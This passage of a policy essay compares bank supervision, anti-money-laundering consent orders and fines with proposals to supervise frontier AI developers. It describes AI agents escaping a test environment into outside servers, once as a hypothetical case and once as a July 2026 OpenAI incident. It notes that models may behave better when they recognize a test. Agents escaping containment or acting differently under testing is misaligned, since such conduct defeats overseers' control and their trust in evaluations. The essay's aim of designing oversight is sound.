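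*Bank Supervision*, a literature review by two of the same researchers, Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but finds less agreement on its costs.

All of this research concerns financial risk, and none of it measures money laundering. That difference matters because a bank's owners lose money when loans go bad, so an examiner who worries about loans has allies in the bank's risk department. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may work by strengthening those people. Laundering mostly hurts outsiders, and the customers who do it pay the bank fees, so an examiner who worries about laundering has fewer allies inside the bank. A dangerous AI model probably falls between the two, because a catastrophe could ruin the developer, but other people would bear most of the harm.

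### Lobbying, and supervision without a standard

Examiners can also be lenient with a firm. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Those banks were riskier and performed worse than the others, so good behaviour doesn't explain the leniency.

A more innocent explanation is that lobbying gives regulators useful information and lets them assign scarce investigators elsewhere. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Lambert wrote that the pattern fits better with regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, but that the information explanation is hard to rule out. The study covers banks of all kinds and enforcement in general, so although HSBC's treatment before 2010 looks similar from outside, the 44.7% figure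 is not evidence that lobbying caused it.

Tarullo criticizes bank supervision on grounds that would hold even if nobody lobbied. When Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable banks failed in spring 2023, almost everyone in Washington blamed supervision, though the three banks had mostly complied with the rules. Neither Congress nor the agencies have said how safe supervision should make banks, so it is hard to say what the supervisors should have done. The shortcomings also lasted for several years under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties, so new leadership would probably not be enough to prevent a repeat.

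Part of the trouble is that senior officials can't easily tell whether an examiner is doing a good job, because the risks are hidden and failures are rare. They respond by prescribing procedures, which leave examiners less room for the judgement they are there to exercise. A bank can then end up answering many minor demands while nobody challenges its biggest risk. Tarullo cautions against reading too much into three failures, and the argument about incentives is more persuasive than the cases.

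Tarullo still thinks banks need supervisors, and gives a good example of why. Early international capital rules required banks to hold capital only against credit lines of more than a year. Banks responded by offering a lot of credit lines that lasted just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did, and wrote it up.

### Wills's argument for supervising AI developers

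Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that AI needs people in that position. The article, from the research organisation GovAI, summarizes a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which sets out when governments should use supervision at all. Together they make this argument:

1. The worst risks from AI are uncertain and the technology changes fast. Detailed rules written today would soon be out of date and might block useful work in the meantime.
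2. Developers know much more than governments do. Some of the most important facts never become public, such as what unreleased models can do and how the company uses them.
3. Officials therefore need to read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff without opening an investigation first.
4. They also need discretion to act on what they learn. They could begin by passing good practices from one developer to another, and later delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.
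5. Giving officials this much discretion is risky. A government should do so only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its aim, the aim outweighs the risk, and supervision could actually achieve it.
6. Frontier AI meets those conditions.

In law, the scheme would rest on a ban. Nobody could train a model above some computing threshold without submitting to supervision.

The claims about uncertainty and hidden information seem right. California had to subpoena OpenAI's records after the July break-in. The claim that supervision could achieve the aim is doubtful, because HSBC's supervisor had access to the bank and discretion over when to act, and it chose to wait.

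Wills concedes that supervisors may grow too deferential, especially when the companies can offer them much higher salaries. They may also act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or hold back useful products. Their remit may spread to issues that other regulators handle better, and an agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers.

Some of these problems have workable answers. Agencies can move examiners to a different company every few years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examine one question at several companies at once, which reveals an examiner who has become unusually lenient. Examiners can inspect model weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The pay gap is harder to solve. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good people, and they will attract some. An agency that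 charges the industry for its costs, as DIGIT will, could also pay more than a normal government office.

A more ambitious proposal, dedicated continuous supervision, would assign each developer a permanent team of supervisors who receive a steady flow of information from the company. Its supporters point out that developers now concentrate their safety tests around releases, but some of the worst risks may come from models that a company is already using internally for research. An annual visit could miss those risks. Permanent teams are expensive, but only a handful of American companies work at the frontier, so few teams would be needed. A team that spends years with one company is also the easiest to capture, so the case for permanent teams depends on rotating their members.

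### The case against

A sceptic could accept the Little Rock evidence and still oppose continuous examination of AI developers. S&L supervisors knew what a risky loan looked like, and researchers could later count the defaults, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. Tarullo's complaint about banks would therefore apply more strongly to AI, because examiners without a standard can approve things without scrutiny or demand paperwork, and can justify either. Their presence might also reassure the public and give the company an excuse after an accident. On this view, a government would do better to write a few clear duties, make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave the rest to the courts.

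This objection is serious, and the HSBC record supports it. But damages are a weak deterrent when the harm is too large for the company to pay for, and even when a duty is clear, somebody still has to check that the company is carrying it out. The objection seems to apply more to how much discretion examiners get than to whether to have them.

A cautious government could start by having examiners check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Because the state laws make the framework binding, examiners would have a written standard from the first day. The government could also limit how long the agency can delay, for example by requiring it to act or give written reasons once a serious finding has stayed open past a deadline. Neither step would help if the framework itself is weak. To address that, examiners would need the wider discretion that Wills wants, which a legislature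 could reasonably withhold until they had shown some competence.

### Supervising the company or the model

A threshold based on training computation, like the one Wills suggests, raises the problem of whom to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should select companies by their size and spending instead of trying to identify dangerous models.

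Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less computing than the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Models like it gain much of their ability from computing done while answering a question, which a training threshold does not count.

Training computation is also hard to define. A legislature would have to decide whether to count a failed run that engineers restart halfway, or the computation used to generate artificial training data, and two states could decide differently. Developers would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold, much as banks did with their credit lines. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American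 firms build frontier systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also have the rules themselves address the company's conduct as a whole. A developer can leak a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither fault is a property of any model. Examiners are well suited to enforcing such rules because they are skilled at judging how an organization behaves. However, the proposal only partly supports supervision, because Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be.

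A spending test would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which may become more likely as training methods improve. A legislature could keep a model-based rule as a backstop for such cases and reserve permanent examiners for companies that spend heavily.

### What examiners at an AI developer would inspect

Most of the evidence that an examiner would want already exists inside the company.

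| Records | How an examiner could test them | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Rerun a sample of tests and compare the raw results with the published report | Staff left out bad results, or barely tried to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Release decisions | Read minutes and messages from the weeks before a launch, and interview anyone who objected | Managers cut a test short, or rewrote the framework to fit the launch date |
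| Internal use of models | List what AI agents may do inside the company, and review a sample of monitoring alerts again | A model had wide access for months before anyone assessed the risk |
| Security records | Check who has opened the model weights and whether engineers fixed known faults | People who had changed jobs could still copy the weights |

Suppose a developer promises four weeks of outside testing in its framework but launches after two. It might still state truthfully in its public report that outside experts tested the safeguards. An examiner would ask for the testers' contract, their access dates and their last messages to the company. If the testers asked for more time in one of those messages, the examiner would have initial evidence for a finding after perhaps a day of reading, and running the finished model would not have revealed it.

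Bank examination methods carry over most directly to a developer's internal use of AI. Monitoring the developer's own AI agents produces a queue of alerts, most of which employees or other models close. An examiner can sample 60 closed alerts and redo the reviews, as at a bank. Evaluation logs are harder to examine. Checking that staff ran a test properly is much easier than judging whether it was the right test, which requires researchers who could earn far more at the company they are examining.

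Continuous examination also requires many examiners. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five AI developers would need 75 to 100, and DIGIT has barely begun to hire.

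## Orders to repair: from confidential finding to validated fix

When a bank is slow to act on an examiner's finding, the agency mainly uses a consent order to force a large repair. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America is worth studying because it is detailed and public, and its first two years went badly. In October 2026 the OCC fined the bank $750 million, partly because the bank had completed few of the significant steps.

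### How a finding became an order

The OCC had already reported a weakness in the bank's customer due diligence, and the bank had failed to make "acceptable substantial progress" in correcting it. Examiners also found that the bank's monitoring system lacked proper thresholds for deciding when an alert should lead to an investigation, that the bank put too few resources into investigations, and that it broke the rules on filing suspicious activity reports.

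The inadequate AML programme and the uncorrected problem each triggered the OCC's legal duty to issue an order. The agency had little choice about that, but it had wide discretion over the order's terms.

Thirteen directors signed the order on 27 November 2024, and the OCC signed it on 23 December. The directors neither admitted nor denied the findings, and they gave up the bank's right to a hearing or a court challenge. In return, the OCC gave up the right to seek another such order over the same known conduct, but kept the right to fine the bank for it later.

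### Who does each step, and who judges it

The examiner-in-charge, who leads the OCC's team at the bank, judges most of the steps.

| Step | Deadline | Who does it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance committee | 30 days | The board appoints at least three people, most of them outside directors | The examiner-in-charge receives the names and minutes |
| Consultant to assess the whole programme | Bank proposes one within 60 days | The bank selects and hires the consultant | The examiner-in-charge can object to the consultant, the scope or the timetable |
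| Action plan | 90 days | The bank | The examiner-in-charge, before the bank adopts it |
| Staffing review | Set in the plan, then yearly | The head of AML compliance, then the committee | The examiner-in-charge receives both reviews |
| Test of the monitoring system | Set in the plan | An independent consultant | The consultant judges the repairs and reports to the bank and the examiner |
| Look-backs | Set in the plan | Independent consultants | The bank decides which reports to file, and the OCC can widen the search |
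| Final validation | None | The bank shows that its repairs work and last | The OCC |
| Termination | None | The board can request it | The OCC, with no appeal |

For most of these steps, the bank makes a proposal and waits for the examiner-in-charge to reply that the OCC has "no supervisory objection". This wording keeps responsibility with the bank, which can't blame the OCC for choosing a consultant that turns out to be useless. But the bank may not hire the consultant, adopt the plan or change it substantially until it gets that reply, and the order sets no deadline for the OCC to respond. An agency that is losing staff, as the OCC reportedly was in 2025, could itself delay the repairs.

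In the action plan, the central document, the bank must list each repair with the weakness it addresses, the person responsible and a completion date that leaves time for testing. The head of AML compliance reports on progress every quarter, first to the committee and the board and then to the examiner.

Because the bank picks the consultants, they have a reason to please it. The order deals with this mainly by giving the OCC access to their work. Consultants must send their reports, including drafts, directly to the examiner, and the OCC can read their working papers and question their staff. The examiner could therefore see if a draft called the monitoring system "ineffective" and the final version called it "developing".

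The look-back, a search of past transactions for suspicious ones the bank missed, starts from the results of testing the monitoring system. Suppose the bank's software added up cash deposits separately for each branch, and so missed the $28,200 that the furniture shop's owner paid in at three branches within one week. The consultant testing the system finds this fault. A look-back consultant then adds up old deposits across all branches, finds the shop's deposits and recommends that the bank report them. The bank can refuse, but the consultant must list every refusal with the bank's reason, and the examiner sees the list.

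A second look-back covers negotiable instruments such as cheques. Look-backs can recover information still useful to the police, but they don't stop new suspicious payments, and they occupy investigators who could be working on new alerts. A bank that did look-backs first could spend a year on old cases while its software kept missing new ones.

### When the repair counts as finished

The bank complies with the order only when it has carried out every corrective action, the actions work and the OCC has validated them. The order adds that the bank needs enough time to show "sustained effectiveness" before compliance can be judged. This test is stricter than the one for closing an ordinary finding, and it comes closer than any earlier step to checking whether fixes last.

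But an order can end without a successful repair. The OCC (2026) explained in a February news release that it ends an order when the bank has complied with every article, when the unmet articles have become outdated or irrelevant, or when the OCC moves them into a new order. Readers therefore need to know which of the three happened before they can tell whether the repair succeeded.

### Bank of America after the order

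In December 2024, a spokesperson for the bank told Banking Dive that it had spent the past year improving its programmes with the OCC and was well placed to carry out the order. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) reported that the bank paid no penalty. The order did not cap the bank's assets either, but the bank needed the OCC's agreement before adding any product with a high laundering risk.

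On 13 October 2026, almost 22 months after the order, the OCC announced the largest fine in its history. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news summary, gives the agency's reasons. More than a year after the order, the bank was still failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to its investigators, a problem it had known about for years. A gap in its monitoring had also let through possible trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise payments as the price of goods, as the furniture shop owner did.

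The OCC also found that the head of AML compliance and the staff lacked sufficient skills. It found, too, that the bank's auditors had missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. The 2024 order had covered both subjects at length.

FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion on the same day and credited the OCC's $750 million against it, so the two fines together cost the bank $1.2 billion. This time the bank had to admit fault, accepting FinCEN's finding that it had wilfully broken the law until July 2025, about six months into the order.

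According to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. Akiva adds in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that it relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to spot suspicious activity. This reliance largely defeats the purpose of requiring a bank to monitor its own customers.

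Under its settlement with FinCEN, the bank must do two more things:

- work with a third party on a look-back for suspicious transactions that its systems missed;
- undergo an independent review of whether its monitoring, its customer due diligence, its checks on accounts held by foreign banks and its management of data actually work.

The 2024 order already covered monitoring and customer due diligence. The foreign banks' accounts and data management now get much more attention. Akiva reports that the reviews will look at particular risks, including drug cartels, Iran and Russia.

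The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs. This reply and the OCC's finding could both be true, because the bank was describing resources and the OCC was describing process, which are different levels among the four levels of change. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because the quarterly progress reports are confidential.

### What delay cost the bank

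The order sets fixed dates for the preparatory steps of appointing a committee, proposing a consultant and submitting an action plan. In that plan, the bank proposes its own dates for the repairs. The examiner can object to a date that looks too late, but the order sets no final deadline for the repairs and no automatic consequence for missing a date.

The order does not by itself remove the bank's status as an "eligible bank", which simplifies licensing, or trigger limits on severance pay for executives. But the OCC warned that it could later restrict growth, business activities or dividends if the bank failed to correct the problems. How much this threat motivates the bank depends on how likely it thinks the OCC is to act on it.

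The order is also imprecise for a 43-page document. It lists what each policy must cover but rarely specifies what result the bank must achieve. It requires "meaningful" monitoring thresholds and timely investigations, but sets no maximum age for an unread alert and no minimum share of planted test cases that the software must catch. A consultant can test whether the bank complies, but must first decide what counts as good enough.

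The vagueness is understandable, because the bank knows its own systems far better than the OCC does, and an order with exact thresholds might lock in the wrong ones. The missing deadline may also not be the only reason for the slow repairs. Bank of America has about $2.7 trillion in assets, several of the steps have to wait for others, and its managers may have made poor decisions that a deadline would not have prevented.

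The order did make the next step easier. The OCC could compare the bank's conduct with a list of repairs the whole board had signed, instead of arguing from scratch about what a good AML programme requires.

### Do orders work elsewhere?

Bank of America has done better with a narrower order. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the OCC ended a 2022 order over the bank's handling of prepaid unemployment benefit cards during the pandemic. At the time, the bank was still struggling with a much broader OCC order. The termination doesn't prove that the repair lasted, but the contrast suggests that an order's scope affects how hard it is to satisfy.

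Citigroup's experience supports the same conclusion, although its problem was not money laundering. In October 2020 the OCC fined it $400 million and ordered it to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve together fined it about $136 million more for insufficient progress, and the OCC amended the order to make sure the bank put enough resources into the work. The OCC withdrew that amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force.

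The $400 million fine did not prevent the delay. A fine at the start costs the bank the same whether it finishes the repairs in two years or in eight, so it gives the bank little reason to hurry. The 2024 fines did depend on progress, and the later withdrawal of the amendment suggests that Citigroup had improved, but it does not show whether the fines, the amendment or several more years of work caused the improvement.

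UBS Financial Services, a brokerage, received a penalty in 2026 for monitoring gaps already listed in its 2018 order. Specific findings were evidently not enough in that case.

Unlike Bank of America, American Express received its order and a $350 million penalty from the OCC at the same time, in October 2026, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026). In a few years it will be useful to compare the two banks, though only roughly, because their violations differed. If American Express also falls behind, that would be some evidence that a fine at the start adds little to an order.

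Statistical evidence covers more banks but is less directly about laundering. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas studied US enforcement actions from 2000 to 2010. In their 2013 working paper, orders aimed at internal controls restrained banks' risk-taking, while actions aimed at financial soundness appeared to come too late. This makes sense, because a bank can fix a control before it makes the next bad loan, but a regulator who acts when capital is already low can't undo the loans that depleted it. The study supports acting early on controls but, like the research on examiners, does not show an effect on laundering.

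These cases roughly fit the idea that orders work best when the repair is specific and testable and delay carries a penalty. Regulators seem to neglect the penalty most often. Bank of America's order provided for plenty of testing but set no definite penalty for lateness, and UBS had eight years to fix gaps that its regulators had pointed out. But a handful of cases can't prove the explanation, and regulators gave the broadest orders to the most difficult banks. The orders against Wells Fargo and TD, which tied the banks' growth to repairs, would test it best.

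### A repair order for an AI developer

In this hypothetical case, a developer's AI agents get out of a test environment and into another company's servers. Investigators find that nobody had reviewed which networks the agents could reach, and that warnings from the monitoring system had gone unread for days. A US regulator with the power to issue an order is also hypothetical, but most of the order could follow the bank model. The figures below are illustrative.

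| Item | What the developer must do | How others validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Within 30 days, appoint three directors, most of them from outside the company | The regulator compares the committee's papers with the safety team's own reports, to see whether managers left out bad results |
| Containment | Within 60 days, block test agents from every outside network except through one controlled gateway | Outside engineers inspect the design, then try to get out using the company's strongest unreleased model |
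| Monitoring | Within 90 days, review every serious alert within 24 hours | Testers plant fake misbehaviour without warning the reviewers and count how much they catch |
| Look-back | Within 180 days, have outside reviewers search a year of agent logs for earlier escapes | A second team rereads a random sample of the logs that the first team cleared |
| Staffing | Give the head of safety enough staff and the authority to suspend an internal use of AI | The regulator interviews staff and reads the record of each time a manager overruled the head of safety |
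| New uses | Give agents no wider access until the regulator says it has no objection | The regulator compares access records with its own replies |
| Termination | Show that the repairs hold for two further generations of models | The outside testers repeat their tests on each new model |

The order should begin by forbidding the developer to delete its agent logs, because a look-back is impossible without them. State law requires developers to keep release reports, but these can't replace the logs because they contain little about what agents did inside the company.

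Testing containment is harder than testing alert software. If the outside team makes 300 independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). A 1% rate would still allow 1,000 escapes in 100,000 attempts. Real attempts are also not independent, since one newly discovered flaw might let every later attempt succeed. In addition, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The order therefore has to require both good test results and a design that engineers can inspect, such as a test machine with no outside connection.

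Monitoring is better suited to numerical targets. The order could require reviewers to catch at least 95 of every 100 planted cases and let the developer choose its software. Officials then wouldn't have to design a system that the company understands better than they do. The developer might train its reviewers to recognize the planted cases, so the testers would have to keep changing them and sometimes copy real incidents from other companies.

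The termination test counts generations of models because a year without trouble may be weak evidence that a developer's controls will keep working. A bank's repaired software will handle much the same kinds of payment next year, but a developer may replace its models several times in that period, and controls that worked on one model may fail on a more capable one.

A supervisor can penalize delay more easily at a developer than at a bank. A large bank can't stop sending wires while it repairs its monitoring, because millions of honest customers depend on them, but a developer can often suspend one internal use of its agents. The order could provide that if the developer misses the containment date, the agents lose all outside network access until the repair passes validation. That would reduce the risk to the public in the meantime. Managers would probably object that a suspension slows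 research and helps competitors, but those effects would also give them a reason to finish the repair quickly.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The nearest existing example dates from October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its non-profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the non-profit and could have opposed the change in court. They let it proceed after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

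Under the commitments, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The non-profit's safety and security committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

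The committee resembles the one at Bank of America but is stronger in one respect, because it can halt a release. But the commitments mostly settle who has authority over safety, and they do not include a dated list of technical repairs for an outsider to validate. They were already in place when OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026. Halting a release would not have stopped those agents, which were running in an internal test. The committee could have demanded better containment beforehand, but only if it had known the containment was weak.

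The attorneys general got these promises because OpenAI needed something from them, much as a bank becomes more diligent when it wants approval for a merger. The attorneys general lost most of that leverage once the restructuring was complete. California's lawsuit over the break-in may restore some of it, because a court-enforceable settlement could include the deadlines and outside tests that the 2025 commitments lack.

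## Fines: when paying costs less than complying

A $400 million fine did not hurry Citigroup's repairs. But fines also have an earlier purpose, which is to make breaking the rules a bad bargain in the first place. A firm that cares only about profit will comply when

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities catch a violation, F is the fine, and L is everything else the firm loses when they do, such as legal fees and departing customers. C includes the profit on any business the firm would have to turn away.

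Suppose a bank needs to spend $60 million a year on investigators and software, and would lose another $10 million a year in fees from customers it could no longer accept. Complying costs it $70 million a year. If it doesn't comply, regulators have a 20% chance of catching that year's violation, and the bank then pays a $400 million fine and loses $100 million in other ways. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, so the bank complies. Small changes reverse the answer:

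| Case | Expected loss | Does the bank comply at a cost of $70 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance, bank pays at once | $100 million | Yes |
| 10% chance, bank pays at once | $50 million | No |
| 20% chance, bank pays eight years later | $54 million | No |

The last row assumes that the bank can earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime. Delay weakens deterrence further when a single fine covers the whole period. Over eight years the bank saves $560 million, even without interest. If its total loss is still $500 million, it makes a net gain even if it knows that regulators will catch it.

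Bank of America's violations ran from January 2018 or earlier to July 2025, so its $1.2 billion fine works out to roughly $160 million a year. Nobody outside the bank knows whether it saved more than that by not complying.

The condition assumes that someone at the bank compares the cost of a fine with the cost of complying. Many anti-money-laundering failures probably start with old software or a careless merger of two databases. A larger fine does little to fix a fault that no manager knows about, though it can give managers a reason to look for faults.

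### Who pays a corporate fine

The money for fines comes from shareholders, some of whom bought their shares after the misconduct ended. *Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?* (Ferwerda and Zwiers, 2022) reviews a long legal argument about whether this is fair. It also describes a practical problem called nullification, in which judges and regulators hold back from very harsh fines because they fear bankruptcies and layoffs. A company can exploit that fear by threatening to close offices.

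Taxpayers may also pay part of a bank's fine. An earlier study by Köster and Pelster, which Ferwerda and Zwiers discuss, found that fines reduced banks' pre-tax profits but had no significant effect on after-tax profits, most likely because some countries let banks deduct part of a fine from their taxable income.

Managers can escape the penalty almost entirely. A manager who cuts $60 million from the compliance budget in 2027 raises that year's profit, and perhaps their own bonus. If the fine arrives in 2035, that manager may have retired, and the new chief executive can describe it as a legacy problem. The bank might have done better to comply, but the manager who made the decision faced a much smaller penalty than the bank did.

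### Banks' profits after a fine

Ferwerda and Zwiers also ran the most direct test of whether AML fines reduce banks' earnings. They collected data on 713 penalties imposed on 36 international banks between 2006 and 2019, worth $227.3 billion, or about 60% of the estimated worldwide total. They added up each bank's penalties by year, which gave them 504 bank-years, 236 of which included a penalty. They then checked whether a bank earned more or less than usual in years with larger penalties, controlling for its size, capital and costs, and the state of the economy.

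For all penalties together, larger fines went with lower profits. At an average bank in the sample, an extra $1.57 billion of penalties went with about $1.08 billion less profit before tax. The pattern changed when they separated the fines by type:

| Reason for the fine | Whose misconduct | Average per bank per year | Profits | Deposit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating interest or exchange rates | The bank's | $45 million | Lower | Slower |
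| Mistreating investors or consumers | The bank's | $317 million | Lower | No clear change |
| Deficient data submissions | The bank's | $2 million | Lower | Slower |
| Weak AML controls | Customers' | $26 million | Higher on three of four measures | Faster |
| Tax violations | Customers' | $16 million | No clear change | No clear change |
| Breaching economic sanctions | Customers' | $46 million | No clear change | No clear change |

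The averages are low because they include all the years in which a bank paid nothing.

Surprisingly, at a bank of average size, with $1.19 trillion in assets, an AML fine of about $305 million was associated with about $107 million more profit after tax. Ferwerda and Zwiers suggest that AML fines may be too low, so that revenue from customers who launder money more than covers them. That would explain why profits did not fall, but not why they rose. A fine might also attract launderers to a bank, or reassure investors who care only about profit that the bank will do anything for money. Ferwerda and Zwiers could not test any of these explanations.

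There are three reasons to doubt the rise. Every bank in the sample paid at least one fine during the period, so the study has no comparison group of banks that paid none. One bank's AML penalties in a single year, $5.1 billion, make up about 39% of all the AML fines by value, so an unusually good year at that bank could have produced much of the result. Banks may also set money aside for a fine before it becomes final, which would put the loss in an earlier year's accounts.

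High profits could also lead to larger fines. If regulators worry about bankrupting a bank, they may save their largest fines for years when it can afford them, in which case fines would go with high profits without causing them. Ferwerda and Zwiers tried to correct for this across all types of fines by using election years, when governments may want to look tough on banks but banks' profits shouldn't differ for other reasons. This works only if elections strongly predict fines. The usual test of strength should score at least 10, and theirs scored between 3 and 4.4. With the correction, even the finding that larger fines reduce profits overall was no longer statistically significant, and they did not apply the correction to AML fines separately.

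The study is therefore fair evidence that AML fines did little visible damage to banks' profits, and poor evidence that the fines helped.

### Investors seem to fear orders more than fines

Share prices might reflect harm that a year's accounts miss, because investors look ahead to repair costs and lost business. In *Impact on The Firm Value of Financial Institutions from Penalties*, Gowin, Wang and colleagues examined 308 enforcement actions over money laundering and economic sanctions against 157 listed US financial institutions from 2000 to 2018. Institutions had lower market valuations in the quarter after a monetary penalty. Neither efficient management nor large institutional shareholders softened the effect.

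Gowin and colleagues' finding that larger fines lower a bank's value is believable, but the size of their estimate isn't. They measured value by Tobin's Q, a firm's debts plus the market value of its shares, divided by its assets. Taken literally, their estimate means that doubling a fine lowers Q by about 4.3%. A bank with $100 billion in assets, $90 billion in debts and shares worth $12 billion has a Q of 1.02, and a 4.3% fall in Q would cut the value of its shares to about $7.6 billion. Raising a fine from $10 million to $20 million surely doesn't reduce a bank's market value by more than a third. The equation has no term for lasting differences between banks, so the estimate probably also reflects lower valuations that some banks had before any fine.

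An event study avoids most of this difficulty by comparing a bank's share price, only in the days around an announcement, with what the wider market's movement would predict. *Enforcement Actions, Market Movement and Depositors' Reaction* (Pereira, Malafronte and colleagues, 2019) did this for US enforcement actions of all kinds from 2004 to 2015. It counted 1,526 actions against 423 banks and had usable share prices for most of them. Over five days, shares fell about 1.36% more than expected after a cease-and-desist order, which is the legal form of many consent orders, but only 0.32% more after a money penalty. For a bank with a market value of $50 billion, that would be about $680 million for an order and $160 million for a fine. With controls for bank and market conditions, only the reaction to orders remained statistically significant.

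Depositors behaved similarly. Growth in demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, slowed by about 2 percentage points after an order but did not slow after a fine.

An important weakness of the comparison is that about 68% of the cease-and-desist orders date from 2008 to 2011, when such an order could reveal that a bank was close to failing. An AML order against a healthy bank does not reveal that. Still, an order can force a bank to give up profitable business, and a limit on growth can cost more than any fine the bank has ever paid. It would therefore make sense for investors to worry more about orders than fines in AML cases too.

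These results are consistent with the ones on profits. A bank can have a profitable year and still lose value because investors expect several years of expensive repairs. Much of that loss is part of L in the deterrence condition, and a regulator who announced a fine without requiring repairs would give up much of that deterrent.

### Weak evidence that fined banks improve

A fine could hurt a bank badly without changing how it works. In *Bank Stability and Enforcement Actions in Banking*, Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues followed Italian banks through 302 sanctions between 2005 and 2012. They reported that the banks took at least two years to become more stable.

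That delay is plausible, since new controls and managers take time. But some of these banks would probably have recovered anyway. The penalties also differed greatly from a billion-dollar corporate fine. The Bank of Italy imposed them on 3,588 individual directors and managers, and the average chief executive paid only about €16,100. Pereira and colleagues cite another Italian study, in which Brogi found that reoffending was extremely widespread.

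A more recent American study is less encouraging. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) reports that enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits are associated with more risk-taking by US banks, and that the association can be markedly stronger when one bank faces several actions. Yurtsev Uymaz, one of the researchers, sees no apparent deterrent effect, according to the University of East Anglia. Part of this link is surely that reckless banks attract more enforcement. Penalties could also make a bank more reckless if its managers try to earn the money back, but we can't separate these two explanations using a correlation alone.

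Like the research on examiners, these studies don't show whether a bank became better at noticing deposits like the furniture shop's. The individual cases remain the best evidence on this, and they are discouraging. UBS, for example, paid a second penalty over gaps that its first order had already listed. Because a fine is a one-time payment, someone still has to check the bank's software afterwards.

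### Effects on banks that paid nothing

Deterrence is mostly meant for other banks, so a fine that comes too late to change the guilty bank could still be worthwhile if twenty competitors see it and hire more investigators.

There is some evidence that competitors react. *The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking* (Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues, 2018) found that after sanctions over lending, unpunished banks behaved much like the punished ones, getting rid of problem loans and lending less. Their reaction depended on how similar they were to a punished bank. This change in conduct is stronger evidence than a fall in share prices. However, banks have a harder time learning from a competitor's AML case. They can see which of their own loans resemble a competitor's bad loans, but suspicious activity reports and most examination findings are secret.

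*Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (2022) reports that enforcement actions in Britain lowered the share prices of both the targeted firms and comparable ones. Investors evidently thought that similar firms might face enforcement next. The fall in share prices gives managers at those firms a reason to check their own controls, but it does not show that they did.

Fines may also deter strong banks more than weak ones. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, models a bank that chooses between strict and lax reporting. Criminals learn which banks ask few questions, so a lax bank gains customers. It also risks a fine, but a bank cannot lose more than it has, so a weak bank has less to lose.

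In another invented example, one bank earns $1 billion from honest customers and a second earns $100 million. Lax compliance would earn either bank an extra $50 million but carry a 20% chance of a $500 million fine.

- The large earner makes $1 billion if it is strict. If it is lax, it averages $950 million, because the expected fine of $100 million outweighs the extra business. It chooses to be strict.
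- The small earner makes $100 million if it is strict. If it is lax, it has an 80% chance of making $150 million and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing, which averages $120 million. It chooses to be lax.

Raising the fine to $5 billion would not change the small earner's choice, because it can't pay even the first $500 million. Only a higher chance of being caught would change it. If that chance were 40%, the bank would earn an average of $90 million by being lax, which is less than it would earn by being strict. Gao and colleagues note that the argument doesn't depend on bankruptcy, since managers who earn a bonus for reaching a profit target have a similar reason to gamble.

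They tested the idea using the number of suspicious activity reports that banks filed in each US county. A lax bank can file more reports than a strict one if it has enough criminal customers. If a strict bank has 100 criminal customers and reports 90 of them, while a lax bank has 400 and reports 160, the lax bank files more reports but misses 240 criminals instead of 10. Counties where banks faced less competition for deposits had fewer reports, by about 11–16% for each standard deviation decrease in competition. Counties with more profitable and better-capitalized banks also had fewer reports.

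The study's best evidence comes from the shale gas boom. Landowners in gas-producing areas deposited their new money in local banks, which made those banks richer for reasons unrelated to crime elsewhere. Counties in other states where the same banks had branches then produced fewer reports. The result held after Gao and colleagues accounted for reports from casinos and money transfer businesses, a rough measure of local crime.

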